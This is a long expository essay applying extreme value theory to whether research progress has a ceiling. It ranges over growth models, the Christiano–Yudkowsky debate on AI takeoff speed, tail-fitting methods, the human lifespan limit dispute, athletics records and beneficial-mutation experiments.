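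In Kortum's model, patents would keep arriving even as productivity approached its ceiling, so patent counts alone would make the field look healthy. Suppose qualities are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, each variety has had a hundred past ideas, and research grows by 5% a year. The average gap to the ceiling is then about 1%. Each variety still gets a new patent every twenty years on average, but productivity rises by only about 0.05% in the following year and by about 1% over all future years.

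The combinatorial increase in the number of recipes keeps growth going when tails are thin, but it uses up a bounded field very quickly. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, so by the gap formula the distance to the ceiling halves with every α new ingredients. At α = 5, twenty ingredients leave a gap of about 6% of the range, and forty leave about 0.4%.

Research might also become unprofitable long before then. In Kortum's model, the owner of the best technique competes with the owner of the next best, and can charge a markup only as large as the improvement between them. An owner whose technique is 20% better can charge 20% over cost, but one whose technique is 0.1% better earns almost nothing. Jones notes that thin tails already cause a milder version of this, since percentage gaps between the best and second-best ideas shrink as research goes on. Near a ceiling they shrink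 even faster. Firms would then cut back on research, and the last part of the gap to the ceiling might stay open because no one is trying to close it.

Steady growth in the past shows that the economy as a whole hasn't been near a ceiling on levels. It gives little evidence about a ceiling further off, because a Pareto distribution cut off at a thousand times the present level would have produced almost the same history as an uncut one.

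### Ceilings that move with the frontier

*Innovation as a search process* points out that researchers learn from the state of the art and stop proposing ideas from an earlier age. It therefore lets the lowest possible draw rise in proportion to the current best. With θ = 5 and a floor at half the current best, one discovery in 32 beats the best, and the average gain is 25% at any level. A constant number of researchers then produces a constant growth rate.

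The same change works with a ceiling. Suppose each attempt gives a level spread uniformly between 50% and 120% of the current best. Two attempts in seven then beat the current best, by 10% on average and never by more than 20%. Seven attempts a year, made one after another, give growth of about 21% a year for as long as the pattern holds. The ceiling on levels rises with the best method and always stays 20% above it.

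Many growth models are built this way. In the basic Schumpeterian model, where each innovation replaces the previous producer, every innovation multiplies productivity by the same factor. Growth is the frequency of innovations times their size, and nothing in the model stops it. These models assume that the frontier moves without explaining why.

Young (1993), in *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing*, offers an explanation with two kinds of progress. Firms get better at making a good by making it, but each technology has a physical limit, and learning slows as producers approach it. Inventors supply new technologies with higher limits. The model has the same structure as a series of bounded fields, each opened by an invention, although it contains no random draws.

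New goods in the model start out worse than mature ones. Young ranks goods by sophistication s, and T is the most sophisticated good that society has fully learned to make. A mature good takes labour in proportion to e^(−s), so more advanced goods eventually take less labour. A good that lies 0.5 beyond T will eventually take 39% less labour than good T, but when it is invented it takes 65% more. The steam engine followed this pattern. James Watt improved it decisively in 1765, yet waterwheels and turbines still supplied 48.2% of the primary power in American manufacturing in 1869.

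Invention and learning can each limit the other. If markets are small or invention is expensive, nobody invents, learning runs out and growth stops. If invention is cheap and markets are very large, people invent new goods faster than they learn to make them, and subsidizing inventors does nothing for long-run growth. Between these extremes, long-run growth depends on both invention and learning.

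Young's evidence for the limits is partly historical. After the thirteenth century, Chinese technology stagnated for some six hundred years while the population grew enormously. Young argues that a hard limit on what experience can teach would produce this, but diminishing returns alone would not, because in the usual model a growing population offsets them and progress continues. China's stagnation has other possible explanations, and a single case can't show which is right. The industrial evidence is more direct but limited. One study of fifty years of British steel-rail production found no significant further gain from experience in the last 25 years. Most studies, however, fitted a formula with no limit, so they couldn't have found one.

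Applied to AI, Young's model implies that whether progress has a ceiling depends on what counts as one technology. Tuning a given architecture may well reach a limit, but the gains from tuning give no information about whether the next architecture has a higher one.

### How many attempts are worth making

The discussion so far takes the number of draws as given. In practice someone pays for the draws, and how many they buy depends on the tail of the distribution. Dahan and Mendelson (2001), in *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing*, study a firm that tests several product designs in parallel and keeps the most profitable one. They solve for the number of tests that maximises expected profit when profits follow an extreme-value distribution.

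de Treville, Petty and Wager (2014), in *Economies of Extremes*, report the solutions for unbounded tails. Let b be the scale of the profit distribution and c the cost of a test. In the Gumbel case, the best of n tests grows with b times the logarithm of n, so the n-th test adds about b/n. Testing pays until b/n equals c, which gives b/c tests. In the Fréchet case with tail exponent a, the best number is [(b/(ca))·Γ(1 − 1/a)] raised to the power a/(a − 1).

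The same reasoning applies when draws have a ceiling. With a ceiling exponent of 1, the expected gap to the ceiling after n tests is b/n. The n-th test therefore narrows the gap by only about b/n², and testing is worthwhile until n reaches the square root of b/c, where c is the cost of a test. The table sets b at 100c.

| Tail of the profit distribution | Tests worth running | Change in tests if each costs half as much | Change in total spending |
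|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, exponent 1 | 10 | 1.4 times as many | Falls by 29% |
| Gumbel | 100 | Twice as many | None |
| Fréchet, exponent 2 | About 7,900 | Four times as many | Doubles |

The scale parameter means something slightly different in each family, so the order of the rows matters more than the exact ratios. If AI systems made research experiments much cheaper, a firm that believed in a ceiling would spend less on them, while a firm that believed in a heavy tail would spend more.

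De Treville and colleagues applied the idea to a venture-capital firm that had received 3,631 proposals over eleven years. The firm evaluated about 700, invested in 35, and turned down another 66 that looked interesting because it had no time to evaluate them. With a tail index of γ, evaluating k times as many deals multiplies the value of the best 35 by k^γ. The returns of companies that had gone public suggested γ = 0.4, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 2.5. Evaluating the extra 66 deals, 9% more, should then have raised the value of the portfolio by about 3.5%, or $5 million on an average fund of $151 million. De Treville and colleagues judge that this would more than cover the cost of extra staff. With a light tail the gain would have been smaller and might not have covered that cost, and with a ceiling it would have been smaller still.

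### A monthly step with a cap

A laboratory tries several ideas each month, and each would improve its current method by an amount drawn uniformly between 0% and 10%. It adopts the best one and builds on it the next month. With three ideas a month, the best averages 7.5%, and twelve such steps multiply performance by about 2.4 over a year. With a hundred ideas a month, the best averages 9.9% and the yearly factor is 3.1. Even with unlimited ideas, the yearly factor could not exceed 1.1 to the power 12, or about 3.14.

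Three ideas a month already give most of the possible speed, and a 33-fold increase in effort adds about 30% to the yearly factor. If gains had the same 5% average but no cap, going from three ideas a month to a hundred would raise the average yearly factor from 2.9 to 16 with an exponential distribution, and from 2.5 to 82 with a Pareto distribution of exponent 2, though rare lucky years would account for much of the Pareto average.

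The cap has this effect only because the laboratory adopts one idea a month. Adopting three a month would raise the limit on yearly growth from 3.14 times to 31 times. If all three of the month's ideas worked together, average yearly growth would be 5.8 times, compared with 2.4 times from keeping only the best. A claim that capped steps limit the speed of AI progress therefore needs two premises that don't follow from the cap, one about how often a field can change its method and one about how many gains can be combined.

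### A high cap leaves room for jumps

A cap on the size of each gain doesn't make progress smooth either. Suppose gains range from 1% to 1,000% and follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 1, cut off at the top. Half of all gains are below 2%. About one in 111 at least doubles performance, and only about one in 1,000 falls in the upper half of the range, above 500%, so a field should expect to make about a thousand draws before it gets a gain that large.

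After a hundred draws, the largest gain would typically be around 127%, and there would be a 90% chance that no gain had exceeded 500%. The record would show many tiny gains and one or two good ones, with no sign of the cap or of the sixfold improvement that might come next. The distribution is in the Weibull domain, with α = 1, but this hardly matters for the first several hundred draws.

Discontinuities are measured in years of past progress, so converting such a step into years requires the field's normal rate of growth. On a trend growing at rate g a year, a step of size s equals ln(1 + s)/ln(1 + g) years of progress.

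| Largest possible step | Trend of 2% a year | Trend of 30% a year | Trend of threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8 years | 0.4 years | About a month |
| 100% | 35 years | 2.6 years | 0.6 years |
| 1,000% | 121 years | 9 years | 2.2 years |

The trend is made up of the steps, however, so the two aren't independent. If a field adopted one gain a year at random from this cut-off Pareto distribution, it would grow by about 5% a year on average, and the largest possible gain would equal about 45 years of that growth. If it adopted twelve a year from the same distribution, it would nearly double every year, and the largest gain would equal less than four years of growth. Each gain is a smaller part of the year's progress when there are more of them, so growth in a field that adopts many gains a year can look smooth even when their sizes vary enormously.

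### The dispute over AI

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two influential writers on the risks of advanced AI, have long disagreed about whether AI will become overwhelmingly capable gradually or suddenly. Christiano argued for gradual progress in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, and the two debated the question at length in writing in 2021. Christiano expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

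His main reason is competition. Many people try to build valuable things, so somebody will usually build a slightly worse version before anyone builds a very good one. An AI system that could transform the economy should therefore come after systems that were almost as useful and had already changed it a good deal.

This amounts to a claim about the gap between the best and second-best draws, and whether it holds depends on the tail of the distribution. With exponential draws of mean 1, the best of 100 beats the second best by about 24% on typical values, and the best of 10,000 by about 11%. With uniform draws, the lead falls from about 1% to about 0.01%. In both cases, progress gets smoother as people make more attempts. With Pareto draws of exponent 2, the best beats the second best by at least 41% half the time, and by more than tenfold 1% of the time, however many attempts people make.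 Christiano's claim can therefore hold without a ceiling, as long as the tails are thin enough, or there are enough steps per year, that no single advance is worth much of a year's progress.

Yudkowsky's best-known counterexample is the human brain. It is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same plan, yet humans have been to the moon and chimpanzees have built nothing comparable to even a hundredth of a spacecraft. He reads this as evidence that modest changes to a mind can have enormous effects. Christiano answers that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for technology, so the comparison shows what happens when selection starts to favor an ability it had neglected. AI companies are already working hard to make their systems useful, so he expects their progress to be smoother.

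The example fits either of two distributions. One, like the Pareto distribution, has rare, very large steps and either no cap or a very high one. A history of small gains is arguably no evidence against this reading, because a hundred draws from the cut-off Pareto above would usually give only small gains. A few hundred well-measured gains would test it better, especially if the failures were recorded too.

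The other reading is that improvements come in small steps, but their effects change sharply at a threshold. Yudkowsky has compared AI with the first nuclear reactor. If each neutron in a pile leads to 0.9994 new ones on average, a reaction shrinks to a four-hundredth of its starting size over 10,000 generations. At 1.0006, it grows four hundredfold. The physicists' last step changed the multiplication factor by about a tenth of a percent, well within any cap anyone would propose. Evidence that AI improvements are bounded would count against Yudkowsky on the heavy-tailed reading but not on the threshold reading. To answer the threshold reading, Christiano's side has to argue that AI's useful abilities develop gradually and don't depend on crossing a single threshold.

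Past technological trends give a base rate for the sudden jumps expected under the heavy-tailed reading. AI Impacts searched nearly forty trends and found ten events that clearly added more than a century of progress to some metric at once. They include the first nuclear weapons, for explosive power by weight, and a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. More than fifty other events produced smaller or less certain jumps. People had suggested many of the trends because they suspected a jump, so a random sample of technologies would probably have contained fewer jumps.

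Ten cases are enough to refute the idea that technology always advances in small steps. They are weak evidence about the size of the steps, because AI Impacts measured jumps in years of progress. In a metric that grows by 0.5% a year, a 65% improvement equals a century of progress, while in one that doubles every year, even a ten-year jump would take a thousandfold improvement. Ten-year jumps should be much rarer in AI than in shipbuilding. If a metric doubles every year, an eightfold gain in a single step equals only three years of progress, too little to count as a substantial discontinuity, but it could still matter a great deal to anyone who had planned on having those three years.

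## Estimating a ceiling from the largest observations

The calculations so far started from a known distribution. A researcher who has only a list of measured results must instead estimate the ceiling, if there is one, from the largest results. The other results hardly help, because two distributions can agree almost everywhere and still have very different tails. Statisticians therefore set a high threshold and study only the observations above it, called exceedances.

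### Fitting the tail

Suppose a laboratory measures the speed gains from 1,000 changes to its training software and finds that 100 are above 20%. The standard analysis takes four steps.

1. Choose a threshold u, here 20%, and note how far each exceedance lies above it.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to these distances. It has a scale σ and a shape parameter ξ, and the chance that an exceedance lies more than y above the threshold is (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ). At ξ = 0 this becomes e^(−y/σ), the exponential distribution.
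3. Look at the sign of ξ. If it is zero or positive, the fitted distribution has no ceiling.
4. If ξ is negative, the chance falls to zero at y = −σ/ξ, so the estimated ceiling is u − σ/ξ.

If the laboratory's fit gives σ = 10 percentage points and ξ = −0.2, the estimated ceiling is 20 + 10/0.2 = 70%. Under that fit, one exceedance in a hundred is above 50% and about one in three thousand is above 60%, so the ceiling is well above almost everything the laboratory has seen or is likely to see soon.

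The method doesn't require knowing the original distribution. Balkema and de Haan (1974) and Pickands (1975) proved that for any distribution in one of the three domains, the exceedances approach a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. This distribution has the same shape parameter ξ as the limiting distribution of the best of many draws, so α is again −1/ξ.

Choosing the threshold is the hard part. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (Belzile, Davison and colleagues, 2021), a review of statistical work on lifespans, explains that if the threshold is too low, the generalized Pareto distribution is a poor approximation and the estimates are biased, and if it is too high, too few observations remain. If the distribution fits well at one threshold, it also fits well at every higher one, with the same ξ and a scale that changes by ξ for each unit the threshold rises. In the laboratory's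 case, raising the threshold to 30% should reduce σ to 8 points, which leaves the ceiling at 30 + 8/0.2 = 70%. Analysts therefore usually plot the estimates for a range of thresholds and pick the lowest one above which the estimates stay steady.

### An estimator that skips the shape parameter

The endpoint formula divides by ξ, so it breaks down when ξ is close to zero. Einmahl and Magnus's 2008 study of athletics records leaves the ultimate record blank for events where this happened. Some other estimators can return a ceiling below the best observed result. Fraga Alves and Neves devised an estimator that avoids both problems.

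Write the observations from the largest down as X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, and choose a number k. The estimate uses the top 2k observations and equals

X₁ + Σ wᵢ (X₍ₖ₊₁₎ − X₍ₖ₊₁₊ᵢ₎), summed over i from 1 to k − 1, with wᵢ = log₂(1 + 1/(k + i)).

If the four largest gains are 52%, 45%, 41% and 39% and k = 2, the only weight is log₂(4/3), or 0.415, and the estimate is 52 + 0.415 × (41 − 39) = 52.8%. Every difference in the sum is zero or positive, so the estimate can't fall below the largest observation. Fraga Alves, Neves and Rosário (2014) prove in *A general estimator for the right endpoint* that the estimate converges to the true ceiling in both the Weibull and the Gumbel domain, if a ceiling exists.

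That proviso matters because the estimator produces a finite number whether or not there is a ceiling. With exponential draws, which have no ceiling, the sum it adds to the record settles at about 0.35 times the mean draw, so it always puts a ceiling just above the record. It can also put a real ceiling far too low. With the laboratory's ξ of −0.2, σ of 10 points and true ceiling of 70%, the largest of a hundred exceedances averages about 52%, and the estimator adds less than four points to that.

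Fraga Alves and colleagues compared the methods on 300 simulated samples of 1,000 draws from each of several distributions. With ξ = −0.2, their estimator's average error was a third of the generalized Pareto fit's on one distribution and about a third larger than the fit's on another. They used the value of k that worked best for each method, which requires knowing the true ceiling.

### How many large observations it takes

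Maximum likelihood estimation picks the σ and ξ that make the observed exceedances most probable. *Robust Estimators in Generalized Pareto Models* (2010) gives the standard error of the estimated ξ as about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of exceedances. *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index* (2004) proves that the estimates are approximately normal in large samples even when the exceedances only approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution.

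The formula applies when ξ is above −1/2, which means α is above 2. When α is below 2, so many draws fall close to the ceiling that the largest one approaches it faster than 1/√k, which makes the ceiling easy to estimate. Estimation is difficult when ξ is between −1/2 and zero.

At ξ = −0.2 the standard error is 0.8/√k, so ξ is two standard errors from zero when k = 64, but 64 exceedances are too few to detect the ceiling reliably. If there were no ceiling and ξ were zero, the standard error would be 1/√k, and an estimate of −0.2 would be two standard errors from zero only at k = 100. Even with 100 exceedances, if the true ξ is −0.2, about half of all samples would give an estimate closer to zero, and the researcher would miss the ceiling. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 180 exceedances.

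| Ceiling exponent α | Shape parameter ξ | Exceedances that put ξ two standard errors from zero | Exceedances for an 80% chance of detecting the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.2 | 64 | 180 |
| 10 | −0.1 | 324 | 760 |
| 20 | −0.05 | 1,444 | 3,100 |

These numbers count only exceedances. If the top tenth of results lies above the threshold, 180 exceedances take 1,800 measured attempts.

The formula roughly matches standard errors reported for real data. In *Human mortality at extreme age*, Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2020) fitted generalized Pareto distributions to the lifetimes of very old people in France and Italy. They report a standard error of 0.03 for 1,210 French people who lived past 108, where the formula gives 0.028, and 0.06 for 415 Italians who did, where the formula gives 0.049. Some of the Italians were still alive when the data ended, and an unfinished lifetime carries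 less information than a complete one.

The position of the ceiling is less certain than the sign of ξ, and the uncertainty is greater above the estimate than below it. With 100 exceedances, the laboratory's ξ has a standard error of 0.08. Lowering or raising ξ by one standard error moves the estimated ceiling from 70% down to about 59% or up to about 95%, after allowing for the scale, which tends to shift when ξ does. Raising ξ by two and a half standard errors removes the ceiling.

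### The dispute over human lifespan

The largest test of these methods concerns how long people can live. Each lifetime is a draw, and national registers supply hundreds of thousands of them. The record is the oldest verified age, 122 years and 164 days, reached by Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997.

Dong, Milholland and Vijg argued in *Nature* in 2016 that the human lifespan has a natural limit. They noted that survival had improved more slowly at the highest ages, that the average age at death of people over 110 had not changed, and that the highest age reported each year had stopped rising. Rootzén and Zholud (2017), in *Human life is unlimited*, objected that none of this identifies a limit. Survival at the highest ages was still improving, though more slowly, and the record would rise as more people reached 110 even if their chances of surviving stayed the same. The highest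 age reported each year also depends on how many people could have reached it.

Rootzén and Zholud instead fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to 566 lifetimes above 110 years, from an international database of ages checked against documents. They could not reject ξ = 0, which makes the remaining lifetime exponential. Its estimated mean was 1.34 years, so a person over 110 has about a 47% chance of surviving another year, whatever their exact age. They found no difference between men and women or between regions. They expect the record for 2018 to 2042 in western Europe, North America and Japan to fall between 119 and 128 years if the chances of survival stay the same.

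Their result depends on a correction for how the database was built. The database mostly covers deaths in a fixed span of years, and people who outlived the span are missing. In the French records, which end in 2017, nobody born in 1910 can appear with an age above 108. The correction compares each person only with the ages at which they could have died and still been included. Without it, the Japanese data gave a limit of 116.0 years, although Kane Tanaka of Japan was 118 in 2021.

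Failing to reject ξ = 0 doesn't prove that there is no limit, although the title of Rootzén and Zholud's paper suggests that it does. Belzile and colleagues simulated lifetimes with a limit to see how often the available data would have been enough to detect it. With 2016 data from the same database, excluding France, they would have detected a limit at 125 years 62% of the time and one at 130 only 40%. Adding the French and Italian data raised these figures to 96% and 80%, and a limit at 135 would have been detected 64% of the time. A limit below about 130 is therefore unlikely, but the data are much less informative about a higher one.

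Milholland, Dong and Vijg (2018), in *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit*, replied that a tiny chance of living much beyond 120 amounts to a limit in practice. This is a fair point for the number of people who reach 110 today, since the chance of surviving twenty more years at even odds per year is about one in a million. But a ceiling makes a difference as that number grows. With an exponential mean of 1.34 years and no ceiling, each doubling in the number of people who reach 110 raises the expected record by about 0.9 years indefinitely, whereas with a ceiling the gains shrink toward zero.

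#### Why the threshold matters

In 2019, Einmahl, Einmahl and de Haan found a finite limit to lifespan for both sexes, contradicting Rootzén and Zholud. They used data on about 285,000 Dutch people who died between 1986 and 2015 at 92 or older. This dataset is far larger, but 97% of these people had died by age 101, nobody had individually checked the ages, and the analysis did not correct for truncation.

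The 2021 review by Belzile and colleagues reanalysed the Dutch data and found that the estimate of ξ climbed steadily as the threshold rose, which suggests that the lower thresholds were too low. Death rates increase with age up to at least 105, and a generalized Pareto distribution can only reproduce a rising death rate by having a ceiling. But in the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for most of adult life, the death rate grows by a constant percentage with each year of age and there is no maximum age.

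Suppose the death rate grows by about 10% with each year of age. The generalized Pareto distribution that matches this curve at any given threshold has a ceiling about ten years above that threshold. The apparent limit is 105 with a threshold of 95, and 110 with a threshold of 100. A ceiling that keeps rising with the threshold is probably an artefact of the fit.

The Gompertz distribution seems to fail at the highest ages, where death rates stop rising. In the French data, ξ was −0.06 above age 105, −0.02 above 108 and slightly positive above 109. The estimated limit followed the same pattern in the review's pooled data from several countries.

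| Threshold age | Estimated limit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | About 135 | 131 to 143 |
| 108 | About 147 | 133 to more than 180 |
| 110 | More than 180, if finite | 131 to no upper limit |

A study with a threshold of 110 can still produce a much lower figure. Fraga Alves and colleagues applied their estimator to 1,272 women who died past that age between 1986 and 2012 and got 122.9 years, half a year above Calment's age, with a 95% upper bound of 133.2. Other estimators applied to the same women gave between 128 and 136. One would expect a low figure from their estimator, which adds only a little to the record when ξ is close to zero. Their choice of k also favoured a ceiling, since they set it where their tests first rejected the alternatives.

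Another weakness is that the data come from a list kept by the Gerontology Research Group. Belzile and colleagues consider the list unsuitable for statistics because it has no defined rule for inclusion and exceptionally old people are more likely to be noticed.

#### Limits for different groups

Robben and Kleinow (2026) argue most recently for a limit, in *Socio-demographic inequalities in the maximum human lifespan*. They followed everyone aged 90 or over in Belgium and the Netherlands from 1995 to 2022, corrected for truncation, and fitted the tail above age 100 using data on 22,170 Belgians and 26,945 Dutch people. Their estimates of ξ were −0.135 for Belgium and −0.114 for the Netherlands, with narrow confidence intervals that exclude zero. The median estimated limit across social groups was 117.6 years in Belgium and 117.7 in the Netherlands.

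They also found that the limit differs between groups. For native-born Belgian widows, it was 115.6 years for those who lived in an institution at 100 and 120.7 for those who lived alone. Robben and Kleinow warn that living alone at 100 is partly a sign of good health. The model also assumes the same ξ for everybody and lets only the scale vary, so any group that dies faster after 100 automatically gets a lower ceiling, even if its oldest members could live as long as those of other groups.

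Their fit looks good across the whole range of ages, but death rates are still rising at the threshold of 100, and most of the people above it died within a few years. Calment's age exceeds the estimated limits of nine of the ten most common Belgian groups. She was French, so this doesn't refute the estimates, but it makes them hard to interpret as biological limits. The stronger evidence comes from the highest thresholds and suggests that any limit lies beyond 130.

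If research ideas also come in groups with different ceilings, the whole field has the same ceiling as the highest group, even if ideas in that group are rare.

### Limits in athletics

Athletics data have an advantage over lifespan data because officials measure each result closely. *How much can a human being lift?* (2026), a study of Olympic weightlifting, traces the approach to Einmahl and Magnus, who estimated an ultimate record for each event and how near the existing record was to it. Later authors refined the method for the 100 metres.

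*Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records* (2025) puts the men's limit at 9.56 seconds, 0.02 seconds below Usain Bolt's world record. The estimate is the median of many fits, which use between 3% and 7% of the performances in the data. Taking the median reduces the effect of any single choice of threshold but does not remove a bias that all the fits share.

The survival of Bolt's 2009 record is weak evidence of a nearby limit. By the 1/n rule for records, if sprinters have made as many attempts since 2009 as before, the record had an even chance of surviving whether or not there is a ceiling. The ceiling estimate is supported by how closely the other top performances cluster below the record.

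### Why estimates go wrong

Several problems can mislead someone who looks for a ceiling in research results.

A distant ceiling is hard to distinguish from no ceiling. The distance from the threshold to the ceiling is σ/|ξ|, so a ceiling 20σ above the threshold has a ξ of −0.05, and detecting it reliably takes about 3,100 exceedances. The ceiling is even harder to detect in a Pareto distribution cut off at a high value, because the exceedances give a positive ξ until the draws get near the cutoff.

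Measurement noise makes a real ceiling harder to locate. Suppose true scores are uniform between 0 and 100, and each measurement adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. About 0.8% of recorded scores then exceed 100, so in 10,000 draws roughly the top 80 are above the true maximum. A generalized Pareto distribution with the same mean and variance as those 80 scores describes only the noise, and its ceiling is near 107.

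False records do the same damage. Rootzén and Zholud put a woman's chance of reaching 110 at about 2 in 100,000. If clerks wrongly recorded just one woman in 100,000 as reaching that age, a third of the records would be false. This is why the researchers who maintain the international database check each age individually. Research groups that report a surprisingly large gain rarely have anyone check it in the same way.

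Small results often go unreported, and this can create a false ceiling if some of the missing results lie above the threshold. Those below it don't matter, because the fit never uses them. Suppose the excesses over the threshold are exponential with a mean of 1 point, so that no ceiling exists, and the chance that a team publishes a result is proportional to its excess. The published excesses then have a mean of 2 and a variance of 2. The generalized Pareto distribution with that mean and variance has ξ = −0.5 and a ceiling 6 points above the threshold. Only one published result in 58 would pass this ceiling, so a collection of thirty would include such a result less than half the time. Raising the threshold until teams publish everything above it removes the problem, but leaves fewer results to fit.

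The distribution can shift while the data accumulate. Swimming times shifted when full-body suits arrived and again when the rules restricted them, and *Ranking, and other Properties, of Elite Swimmers using Extreme Value Theory* (2019) adjusts the world records for this. A limit fitted to one period applies only to the conditions of that period.

Analysts can let the scale change over time and test whether it does. Fraga Alves and colleagues did this for the 1,272 women and found no significant trend at any of five thresholds. A shift is more likely in research, where each discovery changes what people try next. But research also produces fewer results per period, so the test is less likely to detect a shift there.

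### What the largest observations can establish

The data usually constrain the lower end of a confidence interval for the ceiling more tightly than the upper end. To construct the interval, an analyst finds the scale that best fits the exceedances under each possible ceiling, then keeps the ceilings whose fit is nearly as good as the best. Ceilings just above the largest observation fit badly, because many more observations should then lie just below them. As the candidate ceiling moves towards infinity, the fitted distribution approaches an exponential. If the exponential fits almost as well as the best candidate, the interval includes every ceiling above that candidate and has no upper end.

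In the pooled lifespan data, the lower end of the interval stayed between 131 and 133 years at all three thresholds, while the upper end ranged from 143 to infinity. It is therefore much safer to claim that any limit to human life lies above about 130 years than to give a single estimate of it.

An upper confidence limit for the ceiling is easy to obtain when many draws fall close to the ceiling. If we know that 100 draws are uniform between zero and an unknown ceiling, the 95% upper limit is only 3% above the largest draw. For a tail with ξ near zero, similar precision would take thousands of exceedances.

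Many practical questions can be answered without knowing whether improvement sizes have an upper limit. Suppose the laboratory wants to know whether any of its next 1,000 changes will more than double its speed. With the fitted ceiling of 70%, the chance is zero. If the tail is exponential with the same average excess, the chance is about 0.7%, so the same plan makes sense either way. But if AI systems let the laboratory try 100,000 changes, the chance is about 50% with the exponential tail and still zero with the ceiling.

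## Experiments in which every draw is counted

Research papers mostly report the attempts that worked, and selective publication alone can make an unbounded tail look bounded. Logging every attempt avoids this problem and also shows how many failed. Suppose one field gets ten good results from a hundred attempts, and another gets ten of the same sizes from ten thousand. Both sets of results give the same estimate of the ceiling, but the second field needs about a hundred times as many attempts to get equally close to it.

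A complete log also lets someone check whether attempts behave like independent draws. If they do, records should follow the 1/n rule, and testing that rule requires counting the failures.

### Mutations as draws

Biologists have run the cleanest experiments, because a mutation is close to a random draw. They start from one strain, the wild type, and collect mutants with higher fitness, which usually means faster growth. A well-adapted wild type outperforms nearly all of its mutants, so the few better ones are exceedances above a high threshold. Their gains should therefore follow a generalized Pareto distribution, which has a ceiling if ξ is negative. Theorists since the 1980s had assumed that ξ is zero, which makes the gains exponentially distributed.

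Beisel, Rokyta and colleagues (2007), in *Testing the Extreme Value Domain of Attraction*, devised a test of that assumption.

1. Subtract the smallest observed gain from all the others, then discard it. Experiments tend to miss mutations with tiny effects, and this moves the threshold above most of the missing ones. Since ξ stays the same, the only cost is one data point.
2. Fit an exponential and a generalized Pareto distribution to what remains, and calculate how much better the second one fits.
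3. Simulate many exponential samples of the same size, and count how often chance alone produces an equally large difference.

The test works much better on low ceilings than on heavy tails. With ten draws from a uniform distribution (ξ = −1), it rejects the exponential 60% of the time. With ten draws from a very heavy tail (ξ = 1), it rejects the exponential only 20% of the time, and Beisel and colleagues find that it needs about 50 draws for reasonable power. Ten draws are practically useless for positive ξ below about 0.8, and far too few to detect a ceiling with ξ = −0.2.

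Repeating the experiment doesn't help much, because a strain has a limited number of beneficial mutations and the same ones keep turning up in replicates. Beisel and colleagues therefore suggest pooling results from different starting strains or environments. Ten experiments with ten mutations each together provide about as much information as one experiment with 73 mutations, because the scale and shape must be estimated separately for each experiment.

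#### Three different answers

In 2008, Darin Rokyta and others measured beneficial mutations in two viruses. *A General Extreme Value Theory Model for the Adaptation of DNA Sequences* (Joyce, Rokyta and colleagues, 2008) reports that they rejected an exponential distribution in favour of a bounded one with ξ near −1. A ξ of −1 corresponds to a ceiling exponent α of 1, the uniform case.

Joyce and colleagues also worked out how such a ceiling affects later evolution. A record from a uniform distribution closes half the remaining gap on average, but natural selection favours larger gains, so a successful mutation closes about two thirds. The average gain available at the next step is then a third of what it was, and after five steps it is 1/243 of its original size. If gains are exponentially distributed instead, the average gain available does not shrink from step to step.

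The ceiling may come from how fitness is measured. Joyce and colleagues point out that if each extra unit of some trait adds less fitness than the last, fitness can have an upper limit even when the trait has none. Rokyta, Joyce and colleagues (2011), in *Epistasis between Beneficial Mutations and the Phenotype-to-Fitness Map for a ssDNA Virus*, tested how gains combine in ID11, a virus that infects bacteria. Such samples are small, and theirs had nine beneficial mutations. They built 18 of the 36 possible pairs, and every pair gained less fitness than its two mutations' separate gains added together.

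MacLean and Buckling (2009), in *The Distribution of Fitness Effects of Beneficial Mutations in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, isolated 80 resistant bacterial clones, which carried only 15 distinct mutations. They then measured the fitness gains at several doses of the antibiotic rifampicin.

| Dose (mg per litre) | Wild-type growth, as a share of its drug-free rate | Beneficial mutations | Chance of so poor a fit if gains are exponential |
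|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 9 | 27% |
| 2 | 70% | 9 | 36% |
| 8 | 38% | 14 | 4% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 15 | 0.9% |

At low doses, the test does not reject an exponential distribution, although it has little power with only nine mutations. At high doses, it does, because many mutations bring large gains. Rifampicin fits tightly into a small pocket of one bacterial enzyme, so most changes to the pocket stop the drug from binding well. MacLean and Buckling note that when the wild type is barely growing, its better mutants no longer come only from the extreme tail, so extreme value theory makes no prediction about them. Likewise, improvements to a poor research method are weak evidence about the tail, because almost any sensible change improves such a method.

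Schenk, Szendro and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying the Adaptive Potential of an Antibiotic Resistance Enzyme*, found that improvement sizes had a heavy tail. They collected 864 bacterial isolates with random changes to an enzyme that breaks down antibiotics, sequenced 310 of them, and identified 48 distinct beneficial mutations. Most barely raised resistance, but the best raised it 27-fold. Their estimates of ξ, typically between 0.5 and 1, stayed roughly constant as they raised the threshold from one that included all 48 mutations to one that included only the top 20. The estimates also remained positive when they left out the best mutation.

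The same 48 mutations also showed a hint of a ceiling. When Schenk and colleagues converted resistance into fitness, ξ was significantly positive at every dose except the lowest, where it was negative but not significantly different from zero. Their fitness scale assumes that a cell leaves at most two descendants per generation, so no gain can exceed 100%. They think this limit distorts the distribution at the lowest dose.

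So the mutation experiments contain examples of all three domains. The population geneticist H. Allen Orr concluded in a review that there were still too few data to be confident about the distribution of beneficial effects, which seems right. At most, one can say that no single shape holds for all organisms and environments, and that bounded tails are too common to ignore but not common enough to assume.

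### Fifty thousand generations of bacteria

These experiments measure single steps, whereas Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with *Escherichia coli* follows a sequence of steps. It records the state of the best lineages, not every mutation. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* describes the protocol. Twelve populations descended from one strain have grown since 1988, and each day researchers move 1% of each population to fresh food. Each population doubles about 6.6 times to regrow a hundredfold, so 50,000 generations take about 21 years. Researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and measure fitness by letting evolved bacteria compete with their ancestor.

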